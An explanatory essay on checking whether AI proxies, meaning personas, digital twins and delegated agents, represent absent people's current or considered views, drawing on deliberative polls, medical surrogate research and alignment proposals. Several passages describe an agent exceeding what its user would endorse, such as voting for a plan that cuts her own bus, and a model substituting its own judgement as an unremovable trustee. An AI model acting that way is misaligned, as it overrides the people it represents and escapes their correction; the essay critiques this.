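# Checking whether AI proxies represent the considered views of absent people

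## What an AI proxy is and whom it stands in for

An AI proxy is a language model that speaks, votes or comments on behalf of a person or group not taking part in a decision. For example, a town might call an assembly of residents to decide whether buses should run through the night. The assembly meets in the late evening, when the nurses, cleaners and warehouse staff who would use the buses most are at work. So an organiser tells a model to answer as a night-shift worker from the town. The model replies that the main line should run all night and the stops need better lighting, and the organiser reads this reply aloud.

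The reply sounds plausible, but nobody in the room can tell whether the night-shift workers would agree with it. These workers are absent constituents, meaning people who are affected by the decision but do not attend the deliberation about it. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines representation as making an otherwise absent individual's preferences present in a decision through a proxy. The organiser's model works only from a description and does not stand in for a particular individual. Other proxies do, and that changes how anyone can check them.

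### Group personas, digital twins and delegated agents

The organiser has made a group persona: a language model plus a demographic prompt. The prompt can be one line or a long profile. For a study of simulated deliberation in South Korea, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used 640 profiles, four for each combination of sex, age group, education and region, each with a written life story. However rich the story, it belongs to no living person, so nobody can read the answer and object to it as a misquotation. The only check is to ask real members of the group. (Survey researchers who use such personas in place of respondents call this silicon sampling, and their results are mixed.)

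A digital twin starts from data about one real person, such as past votes, survey answers or an interview. If one of the nurses filled in last year's transport survey, a twin of her would use those answers to predict how she would answer new questions. A researcher can then ask her the same questions and compare her answers with the twin's. But she may not know that the twin exists, and she cannot correct it unless its builder lets her.

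The label "twin" is used loosely. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, builds twins of whole Swiss political parties from their lawmakers' records, and notes that these are harder to judge than a twin of one citizen because they have to preserve the disagreements among members. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, describe personalised twins of Brazilian voters. Judged by their inputs, however, the models they tested were group personas, because they were trained on other participants' choices and received only a demographic description of the voter in question, such as a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree in Rio de Janeiro.

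A delegated agent is a proxy that a person has instructed and can correct. On her way to work, the nurse tells her agent what she thinks about the buses. It speaks at the assembly, and in the morning she reads what it said and corrects what it got wrong. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public platform of the same name, where the agent collects its instructions by interviewing its user. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys distinguish delegated agents from twins by whether the person can correct them. A twin may be accurate, but the person can't correct it if it is wrong or update it if their view changes.

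A person who can instruct an agent still doesn't control everything it does. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes action by a person, action for a person and action about a person. A message that someone signs, a message under the label of her twin, and a message that the twin drafts and she approves are different social acts, even if the wording is identical. The bus persona only produces talk about night-shift workers. The nurse's agent acts for her, but it can still fall into what the paper calls an authorization gap, where an agent stays within a broad permission but goes beyond what the person would have endorsed in context. For example, she might tell it to support night buses, and it could then vote for a plan that pays for them by cutting the early-morning service she takes home.

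### Where the idea came from

In the early proposals, each proxy belonged to one person. César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, came up with "augmented democracy" in January 2018 and then presented it in a TED talk. In *Augmented Democracy*, he explains that a digital twin would combine a citizen's data with information about a bill to predict how that citizen would vote on it. Citizens would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, correct their twin when it predicted wrongly, and withdraw their data whenever they liked.

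Hidalgo proposed the twins because people have limited time and attention. Chile's Senador Virtual project had let citizens vote online on senate bills for more than a decade, but each bill drew only a few thousand votes. Hidalgo wanted the experiments to be unofficial and non-binding, and thought the software of the day was too weak to make competent twins.

Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, argued for "voting avatars" that would debate and vote on each citizen's behalf. The paper includes a short story about a woman called Sylvia, whose avatar suggests voting against extra visas for refugees from the Mars colonies. She spends five minutes correcting it and finds that the conversation has helped her work out her own view.

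Both of these proposals relied on the owner's corrections, so Low and Duys are unfair to write that every version of the idea since 2018 has denied people any further say over their twin. The owner's involvement became optional later, when language models could passably simulate a night-shift worker, for example, from a one-sentence description, without anyone having to recruit a real one.

Work with language models has since gone in both directions. Jarrett and colleagues, in research first presented in 2023, fine-tuned models to stand in for individual participants in written consensus-finding. In 2024, Gudiño and colleagues tested augmented democracy on the choices of 267 Brazilians. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, proposed proxies for small investors, whose fund managers now vote on their behalf with little idea of what they want.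 By 2026, Habermolt was running in public, and start-ups were simulating individuals and whole populations to predict their behaviour.

### Deliberation and the deliberative poll

In deliberation, people examine a question together and hear the reasons for and against each option before they make up their minds. No town can fit everyone into such a discussion, so organisers convene a mini-public, a small group that they usually select by lot to resemble the population, and give it time, information and moderators. Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries are mini-publics. Some people they select still cannot attend, for example because they work night shifts.

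For anyone checking a proxy, the most useful kind of mini-public is the deliberative poll, because it records opinion before and after. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised it in 1988, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. It runs as follows:

1. Researchers draw a random, representative sample and survey it on the issue.
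2. They invite its members to a meeting, typically over a weekend, and send them balanced briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal.
3. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and agree on questions.
4. Competing experts and politicians answer those questions in front of everyone.
5. Participants answer the original survey questions again.

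In *The Academic debate*, Fishkin and Luskin describe a version with an extra questionnaire on arrival, which helps separate the change that happens at home, while people read and talk to their families, from the change at the event.

The shifts can be large even on a local question. A 2009 deliberative poll in the Polish city of Poznań concerned the future of a football stadium after the 2012 European championship. Support for a private operator rose from 28% to 48%, while support for management by the city's sport and recreation agency fell from 35% to 16%, and support for city financing of the stadium fell from 27% to 7%. A proxy that matched the first survey perfectly would have been off by about twenty points on each option by the end of the event.

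### Current and considered opinion

Current opinion is what members of a group answer when someone asks them now, without preparation. Considered opinion is what they answer after balanced information and discussion under a stated procedure. Both can be measured because real people give the answers, though considered opinion costs a good deal more to collect. The procedure has to be stated because another briefing booklet or another set of experts might produce a different result. It is therefore safer to read the changes in a deliberative poll as the conclusions its sample reached under its procedure, although the Stanford lab describes them as the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed and more engaged.

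The bus example can be continued with invented numbers. The town surveys 100 night-shift workers, and 70 want the main line to run all night, while 30 prefer minibuses that come on request. The same workers then spend a Saturday going over the budget and the route map, and learn that the money covers only one scheme. The warehouse staff describe the twenty-minute walk from the last stop on the main line, which the hospital staff had never had reason to think about. By the end of that Saturday, 60 of the 100 want the minibuses.

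The organiser's persona answered that the workers wanted the main line, which matched their current opinion but not their considered opinion. Suppose its answer had been minibuses, perhaps because the transport planning documents in its training data favour them. That would have matched what the workers concluded on the Saturday but not what they thought on the Friday. Neither mistake would be visible in the text of the reply, so an assembly could have taken the second answer for the workers' present wishes and voted for minibuses in the belief that most of them already agreed.

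The opinion a person would form after studying the matter alone falls between the two and is easy to confuse with considered opinion. Fulay and colleagues suggest that AI representatives could eventually predict how investors would vote if they had far more time and knowledge, but leave open whether a model could also simulate the result of investors deliberating together. The difference matters in the bus example because a nurse studying the route map alone might never have found out about the walk.

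### Raising arguments, estimating opinion, casting votes

How good a proxy has to be depends on what the assembly does with its output. The least demanding use is to raise arguments that nobody present has made. If a proxy for night-shift workers points out that people who finish at six in the morning need a bus home as well as a bus out, the point is worth discussing even if only one of them would make it. To check a proxy used this way, an assembly can look for evidence that the argument was new to the participants and that real night-shift workers recognise it as one of theirs. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a tool for this purpose at a student assembly, and they caution against treating its output as authentic representation.

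Jang and colleagues argue that surfacing arguments and simulating a population are separate uses that need separate validation. Their agents produced varied arguments on both sides of a question but got the population's opinions wrong. They acknowledge that their benchmarks recorded opinions, not arguments, so they could not directly test whether the arguments reflected real people's perspectives. Without such data, surfacing arguments is hard to score for now, although it is the use with the lowest stakes.

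An estimate of what a group thinks is a statistical claim, which can be tested by comparing it with a survey of that group. Individual errors can cancel out in such an estimate. If a model mistakes ten supporters of the main line for supporters of minibuses, and ten the other way round, it misdescribes twenty people but its totals are still correct.

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) found on a large scale that AI ballots can match collective results much better than they match individual choices. They had language models fill in ballots for real voters based on the voters' personal traits, then measured how often the human and AI choices agreed across pairs of options. For American national elections, with two candidates, individual agreement was 84.5%. For the participatory budget of Aarau in Switzerland, where residents choose among many local projects, it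 was under 6% in the actual vote. Yet under two counting rules that aim at proportional representation, the collective results agreed at about 70% on average. A close match between collective results is therefore poor evidence that any single ballot is accurate. The collective result is also unreliable, because individual errors cancel only when they point in different directions, and a model may lean the same way for everyone.

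Casting each person's vote requires knowing more about them than estimating the group's total support does, as a scheme from Fulay and colleagues shows. A model estimates the probability π<sub>i</sub> that a fund's shareholder *i* will support a proposal, and the shareholder's stake sets a weight v<sub>i</sub>. The fund can add up the weighted probabilities, Σ v<sub>i</sub>π<sub>i</sub>, or first round each probability to a yes or a no. Suppose the model gives each of 100 night-shift workers, weighted equally, a 0.6 chance of supporting the minibuses. If 60 of them do support the minibuses, adding the probabilities gives the correct total, while rounding first gives 100 votes in favor, 40 of them wrong.

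A proxy that votes needs evidence about the individuals it votes for. Jarrett and colleagues test a proxy by replacing the person with it and checking whether the final outcome is worth the same to the participants on average, in the worst case across a whole class of decision procedures. They consider exact imitation of a person's words too strict a standard, since differences of style may not affect the decision, and also too weak, since small deviations can build up over several rounds of interaction. The worst case matters because one wrong ballot changes nothing in a single vote with a wide margin, so a proxy that completely misrepresented the person would pass a test based on that vote alone.

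Even a proxy that never misreads anyone needs permission to vote on their behalf. Fulay and colleagues treat the power to authorise a representative and hold it to account as fundamental to representation, and Low and Duys accept that an agent which can predict a person's preferences does not automatically have that person's authority to act. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) make a similar demand even of simulations that only inform a decision. They say the community should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model. The nurse can authorise her own agent, but nobody can authorise a persona of "the night shift" unless the night shift has some way of deciding as a group, such as a union ballot.

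## Choosing the target: what people think now or what they would conclude

Anyone testing a proxy for the night shift first has to decide what counts as a correct answer. In the bus example, most of the workers favored the main line on Friday, but by the end of Saturday most favored minibuses, so one answer cannot match both results.

Political theorists have long argued about a human version of this choice. On the delegate account, a representative votes as the constituents wish. On the trustee account, the representative listens to the debate and then votes for whatever seems best for the constituents. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee account in 1774, in a speech to the Bristol voters who had just elected him to Parliament. He told them that he owed them his judgement as well as his hard work, and that he would be betraying them if he gave up that judgement to follow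 their opinion.

A proxy that reports current opinion is a kind of delegate. A proxy that reports considered opinion has to predict the judgement that the workers themselves would reach, so it differs from a trustee in Burke's sense, who uses his own judgement. If the model substitutes its own view of the best bus service, it does act as a trustee, but one that the workers never elected and cannot remove. Burke's voters could remove him, and in 1780 he withdrew from the contest in Bristol because he was going to lose.

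Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), thought each side of this dispute was partly right. A representative has to use some judgement in pursuing people's interests. But those people can also judge for themselves, and a representative who persistently goes against their wishes owes them a good explanation. By this reasoning, current opinion is the natural starting point for a proxy, and anyone whose proxy departs from it has to explain why.

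### The case for current opinion

Current opinion is much easier to check. The organiser can survey the night shift next week and compare the results with the proxy's estimates. If the proxy estimated 70% support for the main line and the survey finds 45%, the proxy was wrong, even if the workers would have changed their minds later.

Targeting what people think now also takes them at their word. A cleaner who says she wants the main line may have reasons that no planner has thought of, such as a driver she trusts or a stop outside an all-night shop. A proxy that corrects her answer using the planning documents may discard the information that made her worth consulting.

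A proxy for considered opinion can also let operators substitute their own opinions for those of the people represented. An organiser who privately favours minibuses can always say that the workers would favour them too once they understood the budget, and no survey of the workers' current views could refute this. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned about rulers who override what people say they want in the name of what their "real" selves want. An organiser could do something similar without being a tyrant, or even dishonest, because people easily believe that anyone who knew the facts would agree with them.

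The operator can also influence a survey's results somewhat, since somebody has to word the questions and choose the options. But anyone can read the wording, object to it and survey the workers again.

### The case for considered opinion

James Fishkin begins his defence of the deliberative poll by pointing out that answers to an ordinary poll may reflect little thought. A single voter among millions has little reason to study a policy closely, and people often answer questions about subjects they have never considered. Fishkin likes to cite an experiment in which George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third of the respondents gave an opinion on it. In *When the People Speak* (2009), Fishkin argues that a deliberative poll, unlike an ordinary one, shows what the public would think under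 good conditions for considering an issue.

The night-shift workers had real opinions, because they know when they finish work and how they get home. But on the Friday they did not know that the money covered only one scheme. Many of those who chose the main line may have assumed that the outlying stops would get something too. A proxy that accurately reports the Friday survey passes their mistake on to the assembly along with their preference.

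Another problem with current opinion is that people form it before the discussion. Burke asked his voters what sort of reason it was in which "the determination precedes the discussion", with one group hearing the arguments and another, perhaps three hundred miles away, deciding. Suppose somebody at the assembly mentions the walk from the last stop to the warehouses. A real worker might then change her mind or explain why she still prefers the main line, but a proxy that its operator has tied to the Friday survey can only repeat the survey result.

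Robert Goodin, in *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000), gives a reason for wanting a proxy that can do more than that. A mass democracy has too many people for everyone to hear everyone else, he argues, so much of deliberation has to happen in people's heads, as they imagine themselves in the position of those who are absent. Goodin meant this to supplement real discussion and voting. A proxy could help by giving the assembly something better than its own guesses about night work. It would have to convey the workers' reasons as well as their preference, because the assembly can't do much with a percentage unless it also has reasons to respond to.

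### From extrapolated volition to simulated mini-publics

The idea of AI acting on what people would want if they knew more is older than today's language models. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal people should give a future superintelligent machine. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, and says that giving him box A would not really help him.

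Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to everybody. The machine would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. The last condition reflects the fact that people predictably influence one another. Yudkowsky did not want the machine to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell.

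He also named three problems an extrapolation can have. Spread means the result is unpredictable, so the same person might end up wanting quite different things. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict each other. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. If the nurse switches to minibuses after learning that the budget covers only one scheme, the distance is short, because she would readily agree once someone showed her the figures. A proxy's claim that she would support a parking tax after two years of studying transport economics would be much harder to defend.

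Yudkowsky's advice for ordinary human helpers suits AI proxies better than his plan for a superintelligence does. He says a person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that answer. Even for the superintelligence, Yudkowsky wanted much stronger evidence to act on an extrapolated "yes" than to heed an extrapolated "no". Where the extrapolation became too chaotic, he wanted the machine to leave the question open and call a programmer.

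In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, the machine acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree and otherwise leaves them alone, as with their choice of pizza toppings. This rule does not carry over to an assembly, because the town has to pick a bus scheme even if the night shift remains split 60 to 40 after any amount of reflection. The night shift's proxy therefore has to report the split, which a single "voice of the night shift" would hide.

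Jan Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, described a version that a small team could build with language models. Leike was then leading alignment research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, though the post gave his own views. Chatbots already had to answer questions that turn on values, such as what to say about abortion, and technology companies mostly decided the answers themselves. Real mini-publics could not take over this work, because each one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and there are millions of such questions. Leike proposed recording some real deliberations and simulating the rest:

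1. Collect value questions. Paid workers pick out chatbot conversations that touch on sensitive subjects, fall into a grey area of the content policy or involve a default that people might dispute.
2. Record people deliberating about them. Participants from varied backgrounds gather facts with the help of an AI assistant, discuss the question and try to reach a compromise or a decision. Each of them also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
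3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that participant's written background.
4. Simulate a deliberation on a new question. Copies of the model with different backgrounds discuss it, and a rule such as majority voting turns their conclusions into one answer.

Leike imagined a button beside every ChatGPT answer for objecting to it. Pressing the button would start a simulated mini-public, whose discussion the user could read or join. If the simulated participants disagreed with the chatbot, the case could go to a human reviewer. He wanted real people to stay involved in important decisions, and offered the simulation as a cheap approximation for the many small ones.

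Leike also considered how to evaluate the imitation. The usual training measure, which scores how well a model predicts the recorded text, mostly rewards getting the wording right. The participants could instead rate how well the model represents their values and their way of deliberating. Checking whether a simulated mini-public reaches the same decision as a real one comes closest to measuring what he cared about, but it is the most expensive test because it requires a real mini-public.

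He wanted checks against real people to continue after launch, and pointed out that they work only if the backgrounds in the simulation belong to people who could deliberate themselves. Elsewhere in the post, he claims as a benefit that the system could include the perspective of a subgroup so narrow that it has no members. This is hard to reconcile with his requirement, because a model can produce that perspective but there is nobody to compare it with.

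Leike presented the plan as a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but it falls far short of that. The simulated participants represent people as they are now, so if human values change, people have to record new deliberations. He accepted that this means moral progress can go only as fast as humans do. He also worried that making the simulated people cleverer would change their values, since education tends to change real people's values. And he thought that the models of 2023 were poor at simulating how someone changes their mind. Models are far more capable now, but that does not necessarily mean they can accurately simulate how a night-shift worker would change their mind.

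### Considered under which procedure?

The workers' considered opinion depends on how the Saturday went. Here y<sub>i</sub>(0) is worker *i*'s answer now, and y<sub>i</sub>(d) is the answer the same worker would give after deliberation *d*, which includes the briefing materials, the experts, the length of the meeting and the other people in the room. If the warehouse staff had gone to a separate session, the hospital staff might never have heard about the walk, and most of them might still have wanted the main line. It would be odd to call only one of these results their real considered opinion.

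Defenders of considered opinion can answer that survey results depend on how questions are worded, and researchers deal with this by publishing the wording. An operator can also publish *d*, and can choose it before seeing any results. Arbital describes two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept the other's number, but both can accept the experimental method, which is easier to agree on before anyone knows the result. Residents who disagree about buses might similarly agree on a briefing booklet and a panel of experts.

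The operator can also change *d* and check whether the answer changes, much as Leike suggests rerunning a simulation with different participants. If minibuses win under nine of ten reasonable procedures, the choice of procedure hardly matters. If they win under only five, the results vary so much that the proxy should report no settled conclusion. This test is convincing when real people go through the procedures. When a model simulates all ten, a stable answer may only reflect a fixed bias in the model about minibuses.

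Simulation also makes it easy to cheat, perhaps without noticing. An organiser who can rerun the Saturday in a few minutes can keep adjusting the booklet until the workers reach the conclusion the organiser wants. Arbital notes a similar hazard in coherent extrapolated volition, which is supposed to keep programmers from imposing their own wishes on the future. If they can inspect the result before it takes effect, some of the temptation to do so returns. Fixing the procedure in advance and reporting every run removes most of the organiser's opportunity to cheat.

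A separate problem is that nobody can observe y<sub>i</sub>(d) for a worker who never deliberates. Random selection makes it possible to estimate the result for a group, though. Suppose the town draws 200 night-shift workers at random, surveys 100 of them and sends the other 100 through the Saturday deliberation. If 30 of the surveyed workers want minibuses and 60 of those who deliberated do, then deliberation raised support by about 30 percentage points. The town can reasonably infer that about 60% of the surveyed workers would also have wanted minibuses after the same procedure.

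It still does not know which of them would have changed their minds. The totals would be the same whether 30 moved to minibuses and nobody moved away, or 50 moved to minibuses and 20 moved away. A group persona that predicts the 60% can therefore pass a fair test, but a digital twin of one absent nurse cannot, unless she turns up later. The twin's builder could seal its prediction, invite her to a Saturday session and compare the prediction with her conclusion. But this would test the twin on only one procedure, because she cannot forget the route map and start again with a different booklet.

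### Medical surrogates

Medicine has dealt with the individual version of this problem for decades. When an adult patient becomes unable to decide about treatment, a surrogate, usually a close relative, often has to decide instead. Under the substituted judgement standard, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the counterfactual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that this decision is the right one. The main alternative is the best interests standard, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes as choosing whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being. A surrogate who follows the best interests standard is closer to Burke's trustee.

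Surrogates are rather bad at predicting what patients would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies that put hypothetical medical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patients' preferences correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

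This last finding is a reason to doubt that a delegated agent will be accurate just because its user chose it and talked to it first. It also shows that a surrogate can have authority without predicting accurately. A patient who names her sister as surrogate gives her sister a standing that a stranger lacks, even if the stranger would guess the patient's wishes better. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that surrogates' predictive ability does not justify relying on them, and called for research into whether the arrangement benefits patients and families in other ways.

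According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the idea of a patient preference predictor goes back to 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler made a formal proposal in 2014. They wanted to survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and then predict an incapacitated patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, education and religion. One objection to this approach was that a prediction from other people's answers does not rest on the patient's own values or reasons. The same objection applies to group personas, which work in roughly the same way.

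Some of the predictor's supporters responded by proposing a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient, in effect a digital twin. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend this personalised predictor against its published critics, though they have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype.

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used other machine-learning methods and survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used data likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners did, and the highest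 accuracy was 70.6%. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found a similar accuracy, about 70%, for GPT-4, which newer language models have long since overtaken. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

The Swiss comparison with partners is the most informative of these results because the models and the partners predicted the same people's answers. Comparing 70.6% with the 68% from the 2006 review is much less informative, since the patients and the questions were different. An accuracy of 70% on a yes-or-no question can also be unimpressive. If 70% of people want resuscitation, a rule that always predicts "yes" is equally accurate without using any information about the individual.

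Earp and colleagues admit that nobody can fully validate such a predictor. The patient may have left no record and can no longer answer. Even a patient who recovers may answer differently than they would have before the illness, because it may have changed them. They recommend testing predictors on people who can still decide, by comparing the predictions with what those people say about carefully described scenarios. Where possible, researchers could also study people shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover. This seems the best anyone can do, and it applies easily to AI proxies, since researchers can test a method on workers who can answer before using it for workers who cannot.

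But such tests mostly measure people's current opinions about a hypothetical emergency. *Up close and personal* (Biller-Andorno, 2021) describes a team that ran into the difference between current and considered opinions while planning software to help with resuscitation decisions. The team could train the software to predict the instruction already on the patient's file, the instruction the patient would have wanted, or the one that patient and doctor would have agreed on after discussion. It could also predict whether staff would attempt resuscitation, or which choice would probably be best for the patient. The instruction agreed on after discussion is a considered opinion reached by a stated procedure. A model's 70% accuracy on survey answers doesn't show how well it would predict that instruction.

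### Prediction without permission

Even if a proxy predicted considered opinion perfectly, it would answer only the counterfactual question, and the moral claim would still need its own defence. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, had argued that respecting a patient's autonomy requires someone who knows the patient personally to understand and apply the patient's own reasoning. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understand" means, and that people do not form all their preferences by reasoning. This is a fair reply to the demand for understanding, but it does not establish permission to use the proxy.

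A suggestion from Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, which Earp and colleagues welcome, comes closer. The predictor would draft an advance directive while the patient can still read, correct and approve it. The nurse's agent could do the same before the assembly. It might write that she prefers the main line, but would prefer minibuses if the money covers only one scheme and the warehouse stops would lose out. If she approves this, the agent can respond to the budget without guessing, because she has already agreed to the change of position. The method covers only the arguments that somebody foresaw, so the agent has to go back and ask her about any others.

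*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives predictions the more modest role of helping to decide what is in a patient's best interests. An assembly can likewise treat a forecast of the night-shift workers' views as evidence for a decision that it must defend as its own. This requires far less of a mandate than voting in the workers' name.

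People might also authorise a procedure in advance without knowing where it will lead. *Aligned with who?* reports a 2023 survey of 1,000 Americans about which values to put into smarter-than-human AI. It concludes that respondents may be open to AI systems that follow "reflection procedures", or processes for arriving at better values. But expressing openness in a questionnaire is much weaker than authorising a particular model to make decisions about one's bus service.

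Cristina Lafont's objection applies even to the considered opinions of real people. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues against reforms that expect citizens to defer blindly to conclusions that others have reached, including those of a mini-public. The members of a mini-public are randomly selected, so they resemble the population when they arrive. If deliberation then changes their minds, their views on the issue no longer match the population's. The people at home have not heard the arguments and might not accept them. Lafont calls such deference a shortcut because it skips persuading everyone else.

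Citizens already defer to legislators, and few follow the debates, but Lafont argues that this deference is not blind because voters keep some control over legislators. They have no comparable control over a randomly selected panel, and even less over a simulated one. A sceptical nurse can at least ask a colleague who attended a real Saturday discussion what changed his mind, which she cannot do after a simulated one. Leike recognised part of this problem. He listed as drawbacks that no human would be responsible for a bad decision and that most people would not understand the technology behind it. As an advantage, he noted that anyone could read the simulated discussion, or write up their own background and see how a simulated version of themselves behaved. This would help the nurse find mistakes, but it would not give her any power to correct the decision.

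Lafont does think the conclusions of mini-publics can be useful for starting a debate among the wider public, for example by showing people that they might change their minds if they looked at the issue more closely. A proxy's forecasts could be used in the same way. The assembly could send the night shift the budget, along with the forecast that they would switch to supporting minibuses once they had seen it. The workers could then say if the forecast was wrong.

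### A rule for choosing

These arguments support having a proxy report current opinion by default. It should forecast what people would conclude only if the assembly needs that forecast for how it will use the output, and if somebody has compared the proxy's forecasts with the conclusions of real people who deliberated.

| Use of the proxy | Target | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Raising arguments the assembly may have missed | Neither | Real members of the group who recognise the arguments as theirs |
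| Estimating present support for a plan | Current opinion | Recent answers from the group |
| Advising on what informed members would want | Considered opinion | A stated procedure, and results from real members who went through it |
| Replying to new arguments in a discussion | Both, with separate labels | Evidence for each of the two |
| Casting a person's vote | The person's own instructions | Permission, and a way to ask again |

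An assembly that wants to know whether a plan will work in practice often needs to know current opinion, even if it thinks that opinion is mistaken. When the minibuses start running, most workers will not have spent a day studying the routes. If 70% of workers still want the main line, the town should expect complaints and perhaps empty minibuses, even if a day's study would convince those workers that the minibuses were a wise choice.

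In a discussion, the proxy can say when it is going beyond the evidence. It might say that most night-shift workers in the survey preferred the main line, then add, as a forecast, that the walk to the warehouses might change some minds. Listeners can then give the two statements different weight.

Voting leaves the least room for extrapolation. Suppose the nurse told her agent to support the main line because it stops at the hospital, but the planners move the stop during the meeting. Her instruction no longer serves its purpose, and the agent may predict with some confidence that she would now choose minibuses. It should try to reach her, but if it can't, abstaining is safer than casting the opposite vote in her name. This fits Yudkowsky's view that an extrapolated "no" needs less evidence than an extrapolated "yes".

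An operator who reports both targets should keep the figures separate. Averaging the Friday and Saturday support for minibuses would give 45%, which does not describe the workers on either day. The operator should also report the evidence for each figure. For the first, this could be a survey of 100 workers. For the second, it could be a forecast and a record of how the method's forecasts have compared with real deliberations. A forecast without such a record is a guess, and the operator should label it as one or leave it out. If the two figures favor different options, as they do here, the workers' choice may well depend on something they have not yet heard. The town can then send them the budget and the route map and ask them again before it votes.

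## Finding out how deliberation changes people's views

An operator who wants a proxy to forecast considered opinion needs records of real people who deliberated. The basic record is a pair of answers from one person to one question, such as 7 out of 10 for the main line before the event and 4 out of 10 after it. Good datasets also record which small group the person sat in, and include pairs of answers from a control group of people who stayed at home. Opinions can drift between two surveys because of the news, or because the first survey set people thinking. The control group shows how much of the change would have happened anyway:

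effect of deliberation = (participants' average after − before) − (control group's average after − before)

Such data can serve as a standard for judging a proxy only if another panel's views would have changed in roughly the same way. That depends partly on the size of the changes and partly on their causes.

### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of America in One Room, a deliberative poll in which 523 registered voters completed a long weekend of deliberation in Dallas in September 2019. Participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). They stayed in the same group of about 13 people throughout, alternating between 90-minute discussions and 90-minute sessions with experts. A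 control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions over the same period without briefing or discussion.

Fishkin and colleagues focus on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most of each party leaned toward its own end. The table shows average ratings for six of these proposals before and after the weekend.

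| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
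| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.33 → 3.27 | 5.66 → 5.42 | 2.33 → 2.15 |

Some of these shifts are very large for four days. Republican support for resettling fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for bonds for newborns fell from 62% to 21%. Views on the estate tax barely changed. A no-change baseline, which predicts that opinions will be the same after deliberation as before, would have been very accurate on the estate tax and very inaccurate on the bonds. A forecast that applied the same shift to everyone would also have failed, because Republican support for the bonds started at 15% and fell by only 10 points.

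The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the shift was statistically significant compared with the control group. That count includes the trade agreement, where both parties ended up in favor. But on the Green New Deal the gap grew slightly, from 4.59 to 4.98, though chance could explain that. Among the 21 proposals that had divided the parties less sharply, they moved significantly closer on only five.

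On all 26 proposals, deliberators who had started at 0 or 10 moved inwards, and they moved significantly further than the most extreme members of the control group. The comparison is better evidence than the inward movement alone, because people at either end of the scale can only move inwards.

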